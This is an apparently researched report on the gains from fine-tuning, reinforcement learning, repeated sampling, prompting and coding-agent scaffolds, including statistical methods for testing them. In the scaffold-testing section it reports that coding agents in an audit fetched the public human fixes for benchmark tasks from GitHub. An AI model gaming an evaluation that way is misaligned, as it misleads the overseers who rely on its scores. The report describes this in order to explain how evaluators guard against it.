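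Drawing more samples can also bring a large gain if there is a way to filter them. AlphaCode discards candidate programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement, then submits ten of the rest. The 300-million-parameter version with a million candidates per problem beat the 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times the compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in samples has a CEG above 100. Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate for coding, 28 times more inference for 10 times less training, implies a similar gain.

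Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, drew 256 answers per problem from a more recent model, the open-weight mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the benchmark MATH-500, the model solved 64.5% of problems with one attempt. At least one of the 256 answers was correct for 96.2% of problems, which is what the model would score if a perfect checker chose among them. On the harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 28.5% and 78.5%.

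Without a reliable checker, a user gets only part of this gain. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that both best-of-n and majority voting can miss a correct answer that the model has produced. Suppose the right answer to a problem appears in 20% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%. As the number of samples grows, the chance that at least one is correct approaches 100%, but the chance that a majority vote picks the right answer approaches zero.

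The same problem arises when developers use a model's answers as training data. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned to solve coding puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 7.5% to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had removed the wrong solutions, but only to 21.5% without this check.

The probability a model assigns to an answer may be able to replace a checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduces a way to sample from a base model that favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The method needs no extra training, data or verifier, and its single-attempt results on maths, coding and science tests were about as good as those after RL. But it can't correct a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

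### Fine-tuning on human and model examples

In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. The model first learned to imitate about 13,000 human demonstrations. Then people compared its answers, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and RL trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. Both stages together took about 0.31% of pretraining compute.

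The CEG above 3,900 for human ratings is the product of two lower bounds. Imitation improved ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RL then improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying these factors assumes that a given increase in size would improve ratings equally before and after imitation. No one had a plain model 3,900 times larger to check the result. Apart from human ratings, the largest gains were on TruthfulQA and two summarisation benchmarks, each with a CEG above 130.

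Orca was fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which explained their reasoning in detail on a large and varied set of questions. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute, not counting the compute used to generate the answers. The method needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it can't improve the strongest model available.

Fine-tuning on explanations seems to help in a way that fine-tuning on answers alone doesn't. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared fine-tuning on puzzle solutions alone with fine-tuning on reasoning followed by the solution. Solutions alone raised pass@1 at every model size, but the larger models reached a higher pass@16 when the examples included reasoning, especially on harder puzzles.

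Instruction tuning and preference training are now close to universal. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), deployed systems have almost always had some post-training. Purely pretrained models with more training compute often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best scores among post-trained models rose much more steadily with compute. A curve through post-trained models is therefore a safer baseline for converting points into compute, although a CEG based on it measures only what a new technique adds to current practice.

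### Reasoning training

Epoch AI estimated that o1's gain at its high reasoning setting was worth about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. It repeated the calculation for other early OpenAI reasoning models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding the hardest level of the MATH problem set and a practice mathematics competition called OTIS Mock AIME. Most estimates were between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10, but they varied considerably by test. With up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times larger on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

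Comparing o3 with GPT-4o is more speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few models to fit a good curve. DeepSeek is also a problem because V3, its supposedly plain model, was trained partly using an earlier reasoning model. The calculation is also harder to repeat when a developer releases a reasoning model without a plain counterpart.

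The gain extended beyond science and mathematics. Across the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from both reasoning and non-reasoning models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. The 10% probably understates how much real work is unaffected, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and RL is easiest on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a faster rise in several capability measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks with hard-to-check answers.

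It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training. Epoch AI splits the gain roughly evenly between training and longer output, so if the total is equivalent to 10 times the compute, each contributed a factor of about 3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so the share attributed to training includes some of the effect of longer output. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the initial gain came from longer output and that RL added a smaller but notable boost.

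Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord concludes that RL compute could grow this fast only because it started from a very low base, and that most future gains from reasoning will require longer and more expensive outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast, though it accepts that harder tasks often need more steps.

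### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In the RL that this debate concerns, a program checks each final answer and rewards correct ones, which researchers call RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The main evidence is a comparison of pass@1 with pass@k for large k. Researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct answer:

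$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for large k shows which problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If RL raises the success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises to 40% while average pass@256 falls to 50%.

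Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, across several model families. RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained models could, and they gave high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. But a model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

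Later experiments with small models mostly agree that RL improves reliability, but the evidence that it reduces ability is less clear. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% across six benchmarks and left its pass@64 almost unchanged, at about 76%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic word problems that a model failed before RL but solved afterward. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training was in formatting the answer correctly, although 2,000 further steps produced a modest gain in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why*, pass@64 fell by one problem in 30, but the developers still cancelled a longer RL run because of it, reasoning that more of the same training wouldn't produce new ability.

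One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model led its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, Yue and colleagues had read their base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest word problems it solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also saw the same crossover in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing may explain part of the crossover in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

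A stronger objection, from Chen and colleagues, is that a fall in average pass@k can hide new abilities. In RL, the model typically attempts each training problem about eight times per round. If one of those attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower its pass@256 on other problems. On two harder mathematics benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

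Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. This evidence is a little weak because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a later success may be luck. A second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters with a single training set.

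The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They wrote puzzles based on a game about sorting robots, in a programming notation they had invented so that no model could have seen it. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL failed because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then suddenly improved to nearly 100%.

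This fits with Qu's finding that RL needs some initial success to build on, and shows that partial credit can provide it. But the new skill was narrow, and in related tests trained models did poorly on problems that required a different kind of solution. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also argues that short post-training can't supply basic skills that pretraining left out, and that adding them takes something closer to a second pretraining run.

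The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions, RL mainly improved reliability, perhaps because the model had already learned those solutions.

The evidence that RL adds ability to agents is suggestive but rests on small numbers. In the tool-use study, on questions that required one search to build on another, RL increased the number of problems solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100. The trained agent gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence that RL adds more than imitation is stronger. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same training problems, the agent solved only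 73. The RL-trained agent solved nine problems that the fine-tuned one didn't, and missed only one that the fine-tuned one solved.

RL seems to teach agents, among other things, how to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, an RL-trained coding agent chose a better next step than its base model in 46.8% of situations. After the experimenters inserted an error, it chose a better step in 67.3% of situations and solved the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Recovering from a mistake takes extra turns, so the advantage shrank or reversed when agents had few turns. The measured gain from RL therefore depends on the number of turns allowed as well as the number of attempts.

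### Gains and costs compared

An asterisk marks bounds that use the largest GPT-3 as the plain model and should be about three times lower. Costs exclude labour.

| Technique | CEG | Task range | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20* | Facts, mathematics and dates; over 7 on question answering, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, eight times more demonstrations | About 13* | Open-ended questions | 0.01% | 1, probably too low |
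| WebGPT with best-of-n | Over 220* | TruthfulQA | 0.02% | Rises with the number of answers |
| RETRO | 8 to 43 | Text prediction; almost none on two of four datasets | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Trained verifier | Over 26* | Mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| AlphaCode, 1,000 times more samples | Over 100 | Competitive programming, with example tests as a filter | None | 1,000 |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900* | Human ratings; over 130* on three benchmarks, little or none on many others | 0.31% | 1 |
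| Orca | About 10 | Broad, but only for models weaker than the teacher | 2.5%, excluding the teacher | 1 |
| Reasoning training | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Mathematics and science; little on creative writing or locating photographs | Probably under 20% | 10–20 in output tokens, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

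## When prompting methods help, and why they help less than they did

Prompting needs no training or access to a model's parameters, so anyone who can send text to a model can use it. In 2020, a few solved examples in the prompt could make a GPT-3 model outperform one 26 times its size. Most of the same prompting methods, with the main exception of majority voting, do much less for current models, and some now waste tokens or lower scores.

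### Four methods

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in front of the new case. A prompt for sorting product reviews might be:

> "The battery died in a week." → negative
>
> "Setup took two minutes." → positive
>
> "I'd buy it again." →

A base model only continues text, so examples in the prompt show it what the task is and what an answer should look like. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Examples lengthen the input, and Davidson and colleagues put the running cost at 5 to 50 times that of a plain prompt.

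Chain of thought asks for the reasoning before the answer:

> A teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many are left? Think step by step, then give the answer.

The model writes that 4 × 12 is 48 and then that 48 − 15 is 33. Each result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model never has to do the whole calculation at once. The 2022 version of the method put worked solutions in the prompt instead of the instruction to think step by step.

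Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several answers to the same chain-of-thought prompt, sampled with some randomness so that the reasoning differs. If five runs of the pen problem end in 33, 33, 63, 33 and 27, the answer is 33. On a question with two possible answers, voting over five independent runs would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 68%.

Automatic prompt optimisation treats the wording as something to search over. Software tries a prompt on questions with known answers, has a model propose rewrites based on the errors, keeps the rewrites that score higher, and repeats. Suppose the starting prompt is:

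> Sort this email into billing, delivery or other.

If it keeps failing on customers who want a refund for a late parcel, the search might arrive at:

> Sort this email into billing, delivery or other. A refund request for a late parcel counts as delivery.

The new sentence states a convention of one particular company, which a model couldn't have worked out however capable it was.

### The early gains, and a second estimate

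On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 given at least one example beat the 175-billion-parameter version given none. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that few-shot prompting had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 26 on these tests, or about 9 after the correction for undertraining. The CEG was only about 2 on a test of physical common sense and a test of answering questions in a conversation. The smallest models hardly benefited from examples.

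The early figures for chain of thought come from PaLM. On GSM8K, the reasoning prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than increasing its size to 540 billion did, for a CEG of about 9. On Letter Concat, a symbolic task in which the model joins letters from several words, the prompt helped more than going from 8 to 540 billion parameters, so the CEG was above 67. Gains on most of the other mathematics and commonsense tests were smaller.

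Davidson and colleagues then repeated the calculation using Lanham and colleagues' 2023 results for a different family of models. They fitted a log-linear curve to the plain scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters and calculated the gain for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test | CEG of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| ARC (challenge) | 1.5 |
| ARC (easy) | 1.4 |
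| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |

The table leaves out the eighth test, Aqua, where plain scores fell with size and made the CEG meaningless.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why these figures are so much lower. One is that the larger PaLM models had too little training data. As with Minerva, the Chinchilla correction cuts the compute ratio, here between the 62- and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models, from 9 to about 3. It also cuts the Letter Concat bound from 67 to about 18. The other is that the seven tests involve little mathematics or symbol manipulation. Chain of thought helped most on Aqua, the only algebra test.

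The lower figures are also weak, because they depend on a curve fitted to only two model sizes, which can't be checked. Even so, a gain equivalent to 1.2 to 2 times the training compute is small for a method that can make a model ten times as expensive to run.

### Chain of thought helps with calculation

The same difference between tasks appears across many studies. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

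They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, with the same result. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while scores on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension barely changed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning the problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out the plan, but an external solver did that step better when given a plan the model had written. So a tool works better than chain of thought on many of the problems where chain of thought works well.

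These numbers compare step-by-step prompts with prompts that told the model to answer immediately. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned step by step by default when given a reasoning problem. The 66.9 points therefore measure the gain from reasoning, and a user would have got much of that gain without adding "think step by step" to an ordinary prompt.

### Medprompt, before and after reasoning models

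*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Medprompt, a procedure that combines several prompting methods. For each medical exam question, software finds the most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt as examples. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for those examples, and the researchers discarded any that reached a wrong answer. The model then answers the question several times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. The options appear in a different order each time because models slightly favour certain positions.

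Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from 81.4% (with five fixed examples) to 90.2%. This beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine and which used up to 44 calls per question.

A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave the same exam to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 96.0% with a plain zero-shot prompt, at a lower total price than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. They then added the old methods to o1-preview one at a time, with three runs of each:

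- Five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and few-shot prompting did slight harm on average across the other benchmarks.
- A prompt that described the task in more detail helped a little.
- Majority voting with shuffled options improved the score on every benchmark.

The comparison between 96.0% and 90.2% doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because o1-preview was also a newer model. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 84.4% with no examples, more than GPT-4 scored with five. MedQA also contains some questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, so 96% may be close to the highest achievable score, which leaves little room for a prompt to raise scores. The tests on o1-preview alone are more informative because only the prompt changed.

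On 275 questions from a Japanese medical licensing exam held after o1's training data ended, o1-preview scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Memorised exam questions therefore probably don't explain o1-preview's lead.

### Personas, threats and politeness

A lot of popular advice about prompts concerns tone rather than method. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested some of it in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. Starting with "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Removing the instruction about answer format lowered scores.

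Threats and bribes did no better. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) had five models answer each question 25 times under prompts that, for example, offered a trillion-dollar tip or threatened to kick a puppy. Most differences were small. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the question was important to the user's career changed its GPQA score by only 4 points. A story about a mother with cancer raised the same model's score on a set of engineering questions by nearly 10 points, but had no similar effect on the other models. A fake email that threatened a shutdown made the Gemini models worse because they responded to the email instead of the question.

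That experiment also produced swings of up to 36 points on single questions, but chance alone could easily produce one swing that large over 198 questions. With 25 attempts per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 14 points on a question that the model gets right half the time. The 60-point swings with 100 attempts are too large for chance to explain, so wording does seem to matter on particular questions. However, nobody can say in advance which wording will suit which question.

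Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested personas such as "You are a world-class expert in physics" on six models, again with 25 attempts per question. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On a second benchmark, five of the six models did not improve significantly, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved modestly with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 points as an engineer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA as a "young child", which is probably a fluke given how many combinations they tried. The same model refused to answer about 10 times in 25 when given the persona of an expert in the wrong field.

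Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Why you shouldn’t ask chatbots to act like an expert*, that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but that using one matters less today. The experiments included no early models, so they can't confirm the decline, and personas may never have done much for accuracy.

### Coding agents in 2026

The models in the Wharton reports are now old. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight reasoning models on 24 coding tasks. They work for a company, PointFive, but they registered their hypotheses and thresholds in advance, hid the scoring tests from the agents, and checked the main findings on eight held-out tasks.

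Asking an agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied the open models' reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. The overall success rate was 95.2% with this instruction and 96.5% without it. In the annotated reasoning traces, the agents typically worked out about three extra solutions and then discarded them. Asking for deeper thought multiplied reasoning tokens by 1.6 to 2.2, and asking for certainty by 1.3 to 1.9, mostly because agents checked things they had already settled. Repeating the task description word for word barely changed token use, so the extra reasoning came from the instructions, not the length of the prompts.

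The baseline of 96.5% left almost no room for improvement, so the experiment is much better evidence that the instruction to try several approaches was wasteful on these tasks than that it is useless. On the harder combinations of task and model, the instruction at first seemed to add 4.8 points, but the gain shrank to 0.4 when Weinberger and Hozez checked it on runs they hadn't used to decide which combinations were hard. The choice of overall design also mattered in few of the tasks, and those are where comparing approaches would be most likely to help.

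### Why the gains shrank

Prompting methods most likely help less now because developers train models to do unprompted what the prompts used to request. Instruction tuning lets a model follow a plain description of a task, so users have less need to show it examples of what they want. Developers also began to train models directly on chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning chains improved its results both with and without a reasoning prompt. Reasoning training went further, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for o1.

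The tests on o1-preview fit this explanation well. Examples and detailed instructions, which elicit behaviour that training can also supply, did little or nothing. Majority voting, which adds independent attempts that training can't build into a single answer, still helped. If the decline were only due to benchmarks getting too easy, voting should have stopped helping too.

A cleaner test would give reasoning training to some copies of one base model but not others, then measure how much the same prompts help each copy. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the decline in prompting gains comes from post-training and how much from better pretraining.

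### Where a prompt still helps

Prompting helps most clearly when it supplies information the model lacks, which training can't absorb because it differs from one user to the next. Weinberger and Hozez found an example by accident. Their prompt for efficient work told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. It did no harm on well-specified tasks, but on an ambiguous one, agents with this prompt failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't read a requirements file in the project. Agents with the plain prompt failed in none of five. A line pointing to that file would have helped more than any advice on how to think.

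Optimised prompts can also still raise scores. Nori and colleagues' Medprompt paper cites work in which changing only the wording of a prompt moved a model's GSM8K score by over 10%, although the models dated from 2023 or earlier. On the Japanese exam, Medprompt and voting improved both GPT-4o and o1-preview. But answering all of MedQA cost about $5 for 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and examples, $50 for 92% with GPT-4o and Medprompt, and $500 for 96% with five votes from o1-preview.

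A prompt can also change how long a reasoning model thinks. When Nori and colleagues told o1-preview to take as much time as it needed, it used more reasoning tokens and was more accurate than when they told it to hurry. The coding agents did not benefit from being told to think deeply, but their tasks were easy for them. On a separate set of harder bug-fixing tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that a higher reasoning-effort setting improved success for some combinations of model and task and only added cost for others.

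Early evidence suggests that small models gain less from prompting than large ones. The smallest GPT-3 models gained little from examples, and the benefit of chain of thought usually grew with model size. Personas didn't reliably help GPT-4o-mini either. Small models with little post-training may still gain more from a careful prompt than large ones do, but the evidence here doesn't establish it.

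### How to test a prompt on a given model

Since results vary this much by model and task, the practical answer is to measure. A sound test goes roughly as follows.

1. **Write a plain baseline.** It should state the task, supply the same material and ask for the same answer format as the new prompt. Otherwise a difference in formatting may look like a benefit of the method. The baseline shouldn't forbid reasoning unless the finished product will.

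2. **Set some tasks aside before writing the new prompt.** Nori and colleagues held back a random 20% of each Medprompt benchmark and looked at it only at the end. GPT-4 did slightly better on that part, so they hadn't tuned the prompt to particular questions. The risk is greatest with an automatic optimiser. Suppose it tries 50 prompts on 100 questions and every one of them has a true success rate of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 80% by luck.

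3. **Run both prompts several times on every task.** Average the runs for each task, take the difference between the prompts task by task, and calculate the uncertainty across tasks. More runs can't make up for too few tasks. With 200 tasks, one run each and a success rate around 70%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be noise.

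4. **Record the tokens, including reasoning tokens.** Dividing the average cost of a run by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. A prompt that doubles the cost and raises success from 60% to 66% makes each solved task 1.8 times as expensive. Sprague and colleagues add that a fair comparison should give both methods equal compute. If the new prompt uses five times the tokens, the baseline should get five attempts and a vote.

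5. **Repeat the test when the model changes.** As *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* warns, a prompt that works well with one version may do worse or fail completely with the next. It is worth rerunning the plain baseline each time as well, in case the new model no longer needs the prompt.

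## How to test a scaffold with the model held fixed

Testing a scaffold takes more controls than testing a prompt, which changes only the text that a model receives. A new scaffold can also change which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it still sees and how long it may keep going. Without the extra controls, it is easy to mistake the effect of a broken search tool or a lucky run for a difference in design.

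### What a scaffold does in one turn

Take the date library that crashes on 29 February. At each turn, a scaffold goes through roughly the same sequence:

1. It assembles the context, which consists of its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the text of the issue and a transcript of the work so far.
2. It sends this to the model, whose reply usually contains some reasoning and a tool call.
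3. It executes the call in a copy of the project and adds the result to the transcript, often after shortening it.
4. If the transcript is getting too long for the model to take in, it trims the history, for example by replacing older turns with a summary. Developers call this compaction.
5. It decides whether to stop, either because the model has declared the task finished or because a limit on turns, time or tokens has run out.

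Some scaffolds add very little to this loop. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent as about 100 lines of Python with a single shell tool, through which the model can run any command. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares it with two much fuller scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
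| Tools | Shell only | Shell, plus tools to read, edit, write and search files | Similar to Claude Code |
| Fixed text sent with every call | 829 tokens | 16,581 tokens | 7,025 tokens |
| Transcript too long for the model | The attempt fails | Compaction | Compaction |
| Reply cut off at the output limit | Never happened in the tests | Asks the model to continue | Doesn't ask the model to continue |

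A capable model can use a shell to do most of what dedicated tools do. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5 edited files with shell commands and solved 36 and 37 of 45 hard tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 when it had all its tools.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model version and the reasoning effort. Scaffolds have different defaults, so evaluators should set the effort explicitly and check the logs to confirm that the setting took effect. In a year-old release of Claude Code that Liu and Han tried, extended thinking was off by default, and Claude Opus 5 wrote only about a quarter as much. Hosted models can also change without a change of name. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old API name, so Liu and Han had to treat it as a separate model. Alternating between scaffolds, instead of finishing all the runs of one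 first, spreads any unnoticed change across them.

2. Equalise the budgets and adapters. Every scaffold needs the same limits on turns, time and tokens, and the limits should be loose enough that few attempts reach them. An adapter is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark by handing over each task and collecting the patch. Small mismatches here can cost tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used, which spoiled 13 attempts.

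3. Block the network while the agent works. The human fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public on GitHub. Liu and Han audited 439 early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that 312 had fetched the fix. They discarded all the pass rates from runs with web access and blocked access at the network level, having previously relied on the prompt.

4. Run the same tasks under each scaffold, and decide beforehand which attempts to exclude. A server outage is a good reason to exclude an attempt. Running out of context isn't, because managing the context is part of the scaffold's job.

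5. Rerun at least one setup with nothing changed. The difference between the two runs shows how far results move by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control, comparing two samples from one model because the true difference between them is known to be zero.

6. Compare the results task by task, as in a prompt test. Two scaffolds with the same pass rate may have solved different tasks.

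7. Report cost beside the pass rate, with separate counts for output tokens, new input and cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and usually charges less for. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, estimated that the same job on the same hosted model cost $0.08 with a small scaffold called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the gap came from how much of the input the provider served from its cache, so a dollar figure alone can say little about how much text a scaffold uses.

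### How much results vary between identical runs

Agents vary from run to run because a small difference early on affects everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task from Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

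Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs an old and a new scaffold once each could easily measure a 3-point improvement even if the new one is no better.

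Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop runs from diverging. The two Django runs diverged even though both used a temperature of zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a token. A temperature of zero also lowered one model's average pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the test no longer measured the model as people would normally use it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise.

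A scaffold's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six identical runs with GPT-4 each solved between 17% and 19% of a smaller SWE-bench set, but the agent solved 33% of the tasks at least once. A list of tasks that one scaffold solved and another didn't is therefore weak evidence about what either can do.

Ranking is also hard when all the runs repeat a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

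### Working out the margin of error

If a scaffold solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7.5 points for 45 tasks and 2.2 points for 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, or roughly 15 points for 45 tasks and 4 points for 500. These estimates may be too low for SWE-bench because tasks from the same project may tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark.

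The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, by a factor of $\sqrt2$: about 10.5 points for 45 tasks and 3.2 for 500. A paired comparison does better because two scaffolds usually agree on the very easy and very hard tasks, and only the tasks where they disagree affect the difference. If scaffold A alone solves b tasks and scaffold B alone solves c, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

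The approximation holds when b and c are fairly close. If the scaffolds disagree on 13% of tasks, the standard error is about 5.4 percentage points with 45 tasks and 1.6 with 500. These are about half the unpaired standard errors.

McNemar's test, a standard paired test, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. In Liu and Han's comparison using Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks, Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved 3 that Claude Code failed, so Claude Code led by 2 percentage points. Fourteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 5.7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han compared three pairs of scaffolds, which makes a chance difference more likely, and correcting for this raises the 5.7% to 17%.

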